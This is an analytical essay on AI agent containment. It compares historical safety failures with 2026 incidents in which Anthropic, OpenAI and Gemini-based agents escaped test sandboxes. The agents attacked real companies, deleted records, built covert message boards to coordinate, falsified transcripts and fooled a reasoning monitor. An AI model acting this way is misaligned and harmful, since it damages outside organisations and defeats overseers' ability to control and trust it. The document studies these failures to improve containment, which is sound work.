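
Containing an AI agent is mostly harder than preventing accidents like those with the Therac-25. The machine hurt patients when an operator happened to type within an eight-second window or press a button at an unlucky moment. An agent or a human attacker can search for such a moment and use it repeatedly, so a low accident rate in ordinary use doesn't show that a check would withstand an attack.

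Removing an independent safeguard is just as risky for a sandbox as it was for the Therac-25. Suppose a firewall outside a sandbox blocks an agent's attempts to connect to the internet, but nobody counts them. After months without an incident, the team credits the sandbox and removes the firewall because it slows the work down. The blown fuses in Chicago could have prevented the same mistake with the Therac-25. Teams can avoid it with little effort by recording what the outer safeguard stops before deciding whether it is redundant.

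A second safeguard isn't always enough, because it may depend on the first. Leveson observes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written three decades after the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups that are still in use.

Untested risk figures have appeared in other fields too, including the Space Shuttle program, where managers gave estimates that the physicist Richard Feynman found far too optimistic. A developer who says that an agent has a one in a million chance of escaping should be able to say what was tested, how often, and which kinds of failure the figure leaves out. If the developer can't, "we don't know" is a better answer, as it would have been for the hospital in Yakima.

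## Tests assumed to be cut off from live systems

The hospitals that used the Therac-25 knew that its beam was real, even when they trusted the machine too much. People running a test can make the more basic mistake of assuming that their actions can't affect anything real because they are only testing. Cables, network settings and passwords determine whether a test's effects stay inside it, and they work the same way whatever the people running it intend.

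A team that assumes everything in an exercise is made up also has little reason to watch it closely, so it may not notice a connection to the outside. Anthropic conceded in July 2026 that a hacking exercise containing only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real. Realism makes the problem worse, because a simulated missile attack has to look real to be worth running, so it will also look real to anyone who receives it by accident.

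### The NORAD false alarm of November 1979

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, warned both countries of missile attack. Computers inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado processed reports from sensors around the world and sent warnings to command posts. On 9 November 1979 the computers falsely indicated a mass raid. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) explains that test data had inadvertently entered the computers that produced live warnings.

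At the time, NORAD tested software on the same system it relied on to detect attacks. Apparently, little more than the operators' care kept simulated attacks off the live displays.

GAO had been criticising the system since 1978. Eight contractors and four contract offices had shared responsibility for it, and only one of those offices was at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had made NORAD use a standard type of computer that was too small for the job, so NORAD had to postpone 49 missile-warning requirements indefinitely. According to GAO, nobody acted effectively on its recommendations, and the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, two months before the false alarm.

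GAO's earlier recommendations were weak warnings of this failure because they were about management, replacing the computers and the power supply. An official who read them in 1978 would have learned that the system was poor, but not that testing on it could produce a false warning of an attack.

NORAD may have tested on the live system because it trusted its procedures, or it may have known the risk and had no other machine to use. The programme was years late and $80 million to $100 million over budget, and a separate test facility would cost another $16 million. Overconfidence is probably at least part of the explanation, because an operator loading the wrong data is one of the easiest failures to foresee, and a false warning of nuclear war is a very serious consequence.

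The false warning had to pass other checks before it could lead to a response. NORAD's commander could call a threat assessment conference, in which senior officers judged whether a warning was genuine, and NORAD held one that day. *Defensive Watch*, a later Air & Space Forces Magazine account of the standard procedure, describes how NORAD's command director would immediately contact the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a conference with the other command posts.

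Contacting the sites is a good check against this kind of error because the test data had entered at the computers, and the radars and satellites had detected no raid. A second display fed by the same computers would have shown the same false attack.

After the alarm, NORAD built the separate facility in Colorado Springs, whose computers duplicated the functions of those in the mountain. NORAD could develop and test all its software there, and GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. That was reasonable as long as nobody connected the two sites, because if an operator loaded the wrong data, it would appear only on displays that nobody used to decide whether the country was under attack.

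GAO later testified that false events had continued, but this doesn't show that the separation had failed, because NORAD's false alarms had several causes. NORAD called five threat assessment conferences between October 1979 and June 1980, and simulated data caused only one of them. A rocket body falling out of orbit caused another, and a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading towards the United States caused a third.

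### The faulty component of June 1980

A faulty component in a communications computer caused the last two conferences, on 3 and 6 June 1980, whereas a simulated attack had caused the November alarm. NORAD regularly checked its communication lines by sending the command posts messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. On 3 June the component began replacing the zeros with other numbers, so a routine line check reported a mass attack. The same fault recurred on 6 June, during operational testing.

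The test facility would not have prevented these alarms, because the fault was in the live equipment. NORAD instead added software that compared each outgoing message with the information it was based on, and a display that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. It also replaced the blank warnings it had used as line checks with ordinary communications test messages.

Changing the format was probably the simplest of these measures. It addressed a problem common to the June and November alarms, in which material that existed only for testing reached people in a form they could mistake for a real warning. If a line check has no field for the number of missiles, a faulty chip can garble it without producing a false report of an attack.

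### The open connection in Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic ran what it thought were simulated attacks on a network connected to real companies, roughly the reverse of NORAD putting a simulated attack into a real warning system. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's partner, Irregular, had built the environments, and neither company knew that these had an open path to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

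Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and on 30 July 2026 disclosed three incidents, involving six runs, in which its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Three different models were responsible:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company, where it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's September account adds that it downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
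- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. In about an hour 15 real systems ran it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It went looking for the machine and broke into systems belonging to unrelated organisations.

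The open connection was only one of the faults in these exercises. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to other systems after failing to reach the machine they were supposed to attack, and no prompt specified which systems were off limits. A model that has to keep trying but can't reach its intended target will tend to try whatever else it can reach.

### What the false statement did

The prompts called the exercises simulations, and the models had been falsely told that they had no internet access, so they could explain almost anything they found as part of the exercise. They could infer that anything resembling the internet was simulated, and a realistic-looking company proved little because hacking exercises commonly include realistic details. This inference was fair early in a run but became much less so as contrary evidence accumulated, and the models differed in how they responded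 to that evidence.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on. It reasoned that the company was a permitted target because the exercise network could reach it and the names matched. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The lack of a statement about permitted targets probably mattered more here than the false statement about the internet.

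Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real registry would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the registry was simulated. To test whether the model could recognise evidence that the registry was real, Anthropic showed separate copies of it each piece of output from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model's reasoning during the run had clearly identified about 1% as such.

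Belief in the prompt does not seem to fully explain what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan and added strong evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took steps outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

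The false statement gave Mythos 5 a reason to call its actions harmless, but it does not fully explain why the model took them. Anthropic now says that what the models had written did not justify the strong claims it made in July about what they believed.

The research model did more to find out where it was. It ran a series of tests, concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet, and continued. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped attacking it. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

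The caution was justified. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each additional ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the model tended to stick with a decision to continue, the chance would be lower, and it might never stop.

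In another replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone. A clear way to give up would probably have prevented this incident, and providing one takes almost no effort.

These replays are imperfect evidence of the models' motives, though better than the models' own explanations. They start from edited records of the original runs, and another model often simulates the responses. Anthropic warns that the models may behave differently as a result.

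### Why nobody looked sooner

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified the three incidents, the earliest from April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its disclosure had not noticed anything.

Anthropic had held the evidence for months and needed about a day to find it. In early April the company had begun a large effort to strengthen its defences, moving roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests as they ran,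 but afterwards it generally ran only automated reviews on a sample of the records.

The exercises ran on separate equipment with no access to Anthropic's customer data or sensitive internal systems. That separation makes lighter security reasonable if the danger is theft by an intruder, but it does not protect outsiders from a model that gets out and attacks them. Anthropic said it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

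There is no sign that anyone had warned Anthropic about this particular connection, but someone could have found it by trying to open an outside website from inside the exercise, one of the most basic checks in computer security. Leaving the connection open was a slip, but it was overconfident to tell the models flatly that it did not exist when another company had built the environment and there was no reliable process for verifying the claim.

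The review had a similar weakness. It covered the runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, but the automated search for those runs missed a set that also had access. Anthropic found the missed runs in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a fourth incident, in January of that year, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

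Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare at Anthropic. METR (2026) did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

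### Changes after the disclosure

Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August, Reuters reported. Partners that test such models with reduced safeguards must now commit to a set of practices. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Before the real runs begin, partners should have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution.

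Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the sandbox leaks, the new instruction still applies, but the old sentence becomes false, and a model that believes it will misunderstand whatever it finds outside.

But the new sentence is still only an instruction, and the models did not follow instructions reliably. In one set of replays, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder had come three turns earlier. Some of these runs lasted more than 30 hours, so the model could need to apply an instruction long after reading it at the beginning of a prompt.

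Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks an action, ends the run and alerts a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. In its tests, monitors of this kind reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reviews the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 run because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. This is a common-cause failure, since the same mistake defeated both the model's restraint and the monitor. NORAD's officers could avoid this problem by checking with the sensor sites. A monitor that checks where network traffic is going has a similar advantage over one that reads the model's account.

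Newer models seem to behave better, but not well enough for anyone to rely on their behaviour alone. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in protecting its reputation. In September the company agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish their findings on incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

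In November, METR released an analysis of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, rather than of the break-ins. METR concluded that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is some evidence that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, although Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give.

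### A test with internet access by design

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a superficially similar incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said that it had found no resulting real-world harm and that the model did not escape its sandbox.

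The statement about the sandbox can be true without being very reassuring. If a sandbox allows internet access, a model can reach other people's systems without escaping. Mythos 5 exceeded its authorisation rather than the limits of the sandbox.

The institute knew its test was connected, so it did not make NORAD's mistake or Anthropic's. It may have expected the model to behave better, or accepted the risk to make the test realistic. Giving a model internet access can be defensible, since a test without it may reveal little about what the model would do online. But the owners of outside systems bear some of the risk and have not agreed to it. For tests that need a connection, Anthropic now says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. This condition is sensible, but it depends on detecting the model's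 actions quickly enough.

### Trajectory Labs and the copied website

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested how AI agents behave when their task is impossible, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article that draws on reporting by BleepingComputer. The agents had to obtain the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark belonging to the research organisation Epoch AI. Their instructions repeatedly told them never to stop or give up, but nobody told them to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

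On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and internal records. Epoch noticed and set up a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, it recorded 487 messages, more than 200 attempts to reach the benchmark's evaluation records, and 36,411 requests to a test address it had set up. Epoch's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff, and states that they accessed no private data.

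Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not independently confirm this, so the incident is weak evidence about Gemini. The uncertainty matters less for judging the containment, because the agents could reach the live site whichever model they used.

The researchers also moved the experiment to a local copy of the website. Some agents recognised the substitution, found the real site and connected to it again. When the researchers blocked direct access, agents tried to reach it by other routes.

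Using a copy resembles NORAD's solution, but here it failed. NORAD's test data stayed wherever the operators put it, so a separate set of computers was enough to prevent another accident. The agents were looking for answers they had been told existed, so a copy without those answers gave them a reason to look elsewhere. If the researchers already knew that the agents had attacked the live site, they had been warned of this risk, and relying on the copy while the agents could still reach the internet was overconfident. They needed to close the connection before restarting the agents and check from inside the experiment that it was closed.

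## The warnings before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, whereas Anthropic seems to have had none about the open connection in its exercises. OpenAI's own account records when staff noticed some of the warnings and what they decided. The case is therefore unusually well documented for judging overconfidence, although most of the documents come from OpenAI itself.

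### Two precedents

In September 2024 OpenAI published a safety report, called a system card, for its new model o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. In one hacking exercise, the machine o1 was supposed to attack failed to start because of a fault in the test equipment. The model searched the network, found a misconfiguration that let it control the computer hosting the exercise, and used this to read the answer. OpenAI considered this benign troubleshooting. It also noted that when the goal proved impossible, the model had gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

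Nobody had asked o1 to do this, and it harmed nobody. The episode was a fairly precise warning that a model might leave its exercise when the exercise is broken. It showed much less about how far a model could get, because o1 used access that somebody had left open and did not have to find a new flaw.

According to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a researcher had challenged an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to escape an isolated system and send a message back, and that the model did both. The test is good evidence that the model could do these things, but because the researcher asked for them, it is poor evidence of what the model would do unprompted.

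Anthropic said that the model then took "additional, more concerning actions". Business Standard describes a multistep process for reaching the wider internet. It is hard to say whether this was one of those actions, since the model needed some outside connection to deliver the message. The clearest unrequested act was posting details of its escape on several obscure but public websites.

In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its models might soon develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, according to Reuters' *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025). Barry (2026) writes in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had led Epoch AI to expect that leading models could carry out this kind of attack.

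The general danger was therefore well known by the spring of 2026. OpenAI could not learn from any of these warnings which part of its sandbox would fail, but it could learn that from the events of May and June.

### A sandbox with a shared service

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August 2026, describes the test environment. Each sandbox gave an agent a computer with tools such as a command line, a browser and a way to install software. Separate controls determined what the sandbox could reach on the network. OpenAI intended these controls to prevent uncontrolled connections and visits to prohibited destinations, and to let staff trace what each model did online. It also intended most agents to work without contact with one another.

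An agent that writes programs usually needs code packages written by other people. Letting every sandbox download these from public websites would have required the internet access OpenAI was trying to block, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. The server fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the sandboxes.

This arrangement blocks direct connections, but it keeps agents offline only if the server fetches nothing but packages. Many sandboxes also logged in to the same server with the same credentials, so one agent could find what another had left there. Lampson had pointed out in 1973 that programs sharing a resource can use it to signal to each other.

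On 1 July 2026, ten days before the breach, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on building sandboxes for agents. The technology news site The Stack reports that he warned of models trying to take control of their machines in an "overzealous" attempt to help. He recommended running each sandbox in a small virtual machine, but said escape would still be possible. His caution was sound, but it concerned models breaking out of the sandbox itself, and the agents reached the internet mainly through the package server. OpenAI had apparently not adopted the design he recommended everywhere either, since it made the design compulsory in this research environment only on 20 July.

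Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents did not need such a server, because they could have asked a person or another agent to put the packages in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests normally use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction. Asking for packages might have been slow for a company running tens of thousands of agents at once. But OpenAI removed the server from the environment after the breach, so it could evidently do at least some of its work without one.

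### From the first signs to detection

The table below follows OpenAI's technical report. ExploitGym, which appears several times, is an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. | No record that anyone noticed | No decision recorded |
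| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for one another on the server. One agent used a leaked Hugging Face login to look for a missing file. | No record that anyone noticed | No decision recorded |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server. | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some disallowed internet access. | No decision recorded |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. | No record that anyone noticed that day | No decision recorded |
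| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. They found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network. | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by the agents brought the server down. | Responders found a takeover at administrator level. The leaders of the response were unaware of the message board. | Staff took the server offline, closed the known holes, rebuilt it and told JFrog about a flaw. |
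| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed. | Responders knew about the takeover and the repairs. | OpenAI restarted the evaluations on the rebuilt server. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board. | No record that anyone noticed | The evaluations continued. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI did not know. | The evaluations continued. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. | OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents. | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask about its data. |
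| 19–20 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity linked to the server. | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and, on 20 July, connected it with Hugging Face. | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and informed Hugging Face. |

In the breach, the agents used leaked logins and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copy private data. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

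The observations of May and June were much more useful warnings than the forecasts that came before them. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, someone at OpenAI saw agents on the internet when they should have been offline. On 27 June responders identified the evaluation, the server and the message board. The breach two weeks later involved the same evaluation, a rebuilt server of the same kind and a new message board.

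OpenAI says that during the July response, the leaders responsible were not aware of the message board or its significance. This is consistent with the June entry if the on-call staff's findings never reached them. It excuses those leaders more than the company, because the evidence available to a developer includes its own staff's findings.

The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says "should have" instead. The summary's wording is more candid because it admits that the response should have come earlier, whereas almost any signal could have triggered a response.

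The decision of 27 June is partly defensible, because agents in a hacking test will probably scan networks, which may set off security alerts even when nothing is wrong. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts its staff received that month. But the responders had looked beyond the alert and found the messages and the route into the network, so they had much more than an ambiguous signal.

### The restart on 7 July

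Restarting the evaluations is harder to defend. The responders didn't know about the message board, but they had just established that somebody had taken over the server between the sandboxes and the internet, and they had traced enough of the takeover to revoke the agents' credentials. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the vulnerable paths they knew of and restricted the requests agents could make. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. Evaluations resumed the next day, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

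Anderson's panel had criticised this practice of patching known holes in 1972. The three failures were some evidence that the new restrictions worked, but very weak evidence that agents which had already found several ways to misuse the server would not find another.

The repair also could not undo what the model had learned. It deleted the notes on the message board, but OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack while the earlier board and internet route were open. The company later reviewed one of the training runs behind this model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common as training went on. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Some of the probing had earned the model a reward, which makes a model more likely to repeat what it did.

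OpenAI would have gained most by closing the route in late May, because the agents would then have had fewer opportunities to practise using it in later training. Stopping the run on 27 June might only have postponed a breach, because the model had already had weeks of this training.

### What outside investigators could check

The best outside account of the attack is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

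OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the board. But containment can fail even if only one agent finds a way out. If each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will. If the agents can also communicate, the others can learn the method by reading about it. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90% quickly joined in.

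Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The failed attempt of 8 May had also begun with an impossible task, as had the o1 episode in 2024. By July OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents given an impossible task would look for other routes. Such tasks are hard to remove, though, because nobody can always tell beforehand which ones have no solution.

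OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and the other investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a general way to produce the expected answers within hours, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

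The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, because there was so much material. Their data omitted a small fraction of the activity, and agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

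OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they mention in the text. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

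The limits on subject matter are more important for the question of overconfidence. The investigators did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm it. Their work is good evidence of the scale of the attack, but the account of what staff knew in May and June, and why they let the runs continue, comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

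That account may be incomplete. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, later found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, researchers say the activity appeared to go beyond what OpenAI had described in August. They thought it resembled a search for ways into the network, but saw no evidence that the agents had got in. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

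### Warnings from inside the company

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident. OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* reproduces the passage, which cites unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. They said earlier tests had shown that models could escape their environments and attempt real-world damage.

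There is good evidence of earlier escapes. OpenAI's technical report describes agents getting onto the internet in May. An OpenAI employee told *TIME* that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The day before it disclosed the breach, OpenAI wrote that models on long tasks had tried to leave their sandboxes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

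The claim that somebody had warned OpenAI about its training is less certain. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of this behaviour, which makes the warning plausible but doesn't show that anybody gave it.

There is stronger evidence of a different warning, about monitoring. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two employees wrote to top executives months before the breach because they worried that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no extra security measures followed. *The New York Times*, which published the report, had seen messages from this exchange, so the account of it doesn't depend only on people's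 memories.

OpenAI has since confirmed that it had systems to read models' reasoning for signs of trouble but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its methods after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and the people who received the 27 June alert let the run continue.

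### The case for and against overconfidence

OpenAI says that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It also says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Some of the controls worked. On 9 July, for example, they blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, before the agent got around them through the package server.

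In *Autonomous Threat*, Conger quotes Deirdre Mulligan, who studies security and AI at the University of California, Berkeley, as saying that OpenAI "did not adequately create a sandbox". *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a public-relations opportunity.

The critics are largely right about the design, which depended too heavily on one piece of software being unbreakable. Developers can't patch a flaw they don't know about, but they can assume one exists and limit what happens when a program finds it. Ormandy had recommended this for virtual machines in 2007. OpenAI had a particularly strong reason to do so, because it had predicted that its models would find unknown flaws and was using ExploitGym to measure how well they could exploit software.

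However, an inadequate design does not by itself prove overconfidence. The executives' reply to the two employees suggests another explanation, that they put the release date ahead of security. If they thought a breach was fairly likely and went ahead anyway, they were knowingly risking other people's systems, like the hypothetical team that ran its agent despite a known leak.

OpenAI's conduct after the breach suggests that at least some of its staff trusted the sandbox. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It did not suspect its agents until after a separate alert on 19 July, even though less than two weeks before the announcement it had dealt with a takeover of its own package server during tests of hacking agents. If OpenAI had seriously doubted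 its containment, it would probably have checked its own agents first.

Hindsight makes the warnings look stronger than they were at the time, especially the early ones. The table lists a few events from months of activity, selected because of what happened later, and four people told Reuters that OpenAI's evaluations produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. The design and the decision of 27 June may reflect some mixture of trust, haste and poor communication. Hindsight matters much less for the restart, because the responders had already opened a security incident and identified the takeover. By then OpenAI had enough evidence to doubt that two days of repairs would hold, so the restart was overconfident unless the people who approved it knew that the agents might well get out again.

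### The recurrence in September

In its August report, OpenAI promised two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work. It also began to require monitoring of the models' reasoning in all training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach.

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported, citing OpenAI. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had also said that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Both the September incident and the earlier ones may have contributed.

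OpenAI therefore still had not found a way to keep its agents offline, even after its most embarrassing failure. Its response was much better than in June, when staff found agents misusing the server and let the run continue. This time it stopped the run and also paused work that had not visibly failed. Querying a chatbot is far less harmful than breaking into a company, but the same gap might have let an agent do something worse.

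OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It was presumably also confident on 7 July, so the evidence behind the decision matters more than OpenAI's confidence. In October it published isolation tests in which agents attacked its defences with extensive help. Those tests are a much better basis for restarting than three failed connection attempts.

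## Restricted access to models and hacking tools

Under restricted access, only people chosen by a system's owner may run or copy it. This is meant to keep outsiders from reaching the system, whereas a sandbox is supposed to confine the program itself. The restriction depends on how careful the chosen people are with their copies and passwords, and on nobody else building the same thing.

### Four ways to restrict access

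The most important part of an AI model to protect is usually its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, train away its safeguards and make more copies. Owners of models and hacking tools restrict access in four main ways:

- Secrecy means that the owner keeps the system to itself. A thief can defeat it, and so can anyone who discovers the same thing independently.
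- In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker version first and stronger ones later, and looks for misuse in between. A leak can end the schedule early, and the schedule loses its point once somebody else publishes an equivalent.
- A licence for researchers gives copies to people who promise to follow certain terms. One person who breaks the promise is enough to defeat it.
- With access through a company's servers, users send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay with the company. Stolen weights would defeat this entirely, while stolen passwords defeat it until somebody cancels them.

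In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its servers before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

Criminals now routinely sell stolen access to company servers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Google's research on services that collect stolen credentials and resell access to AI models. One of them, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for what it claims is unlimited use of the most advanced models. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night has also announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the thefts and revoked the keys, which would not stop someone who already had a copy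 of a model's weights.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, had a hacking tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft, which would have repaired the flaw.

Intelligence officials call a flaw NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", if they believe only their own side can exploit it. It isn't clear that the NSA put EternalBlue in this category, but keeping such a tool for five years makes most sense if others are unlikely to obtain it.

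The *Daily Herald*'s *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a reprint of a May 2017 *Washington Post* report, is the main source here on the agency's internal discussions. It relies on former employees who spoke anonymously, and the NSA did not respond to requests for comment. The former employees said the people entrusted with EternalBlue marvelled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it got out. Some officials discussed whether to tell Microsoft. But one former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite".

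The former employees also recalled that a senior supervisor at first had to approve each target. They said this was because early versions of the tool tended to crash the computers they attacked. Requiring approval for targets does not prevent someone from stealing the tool.

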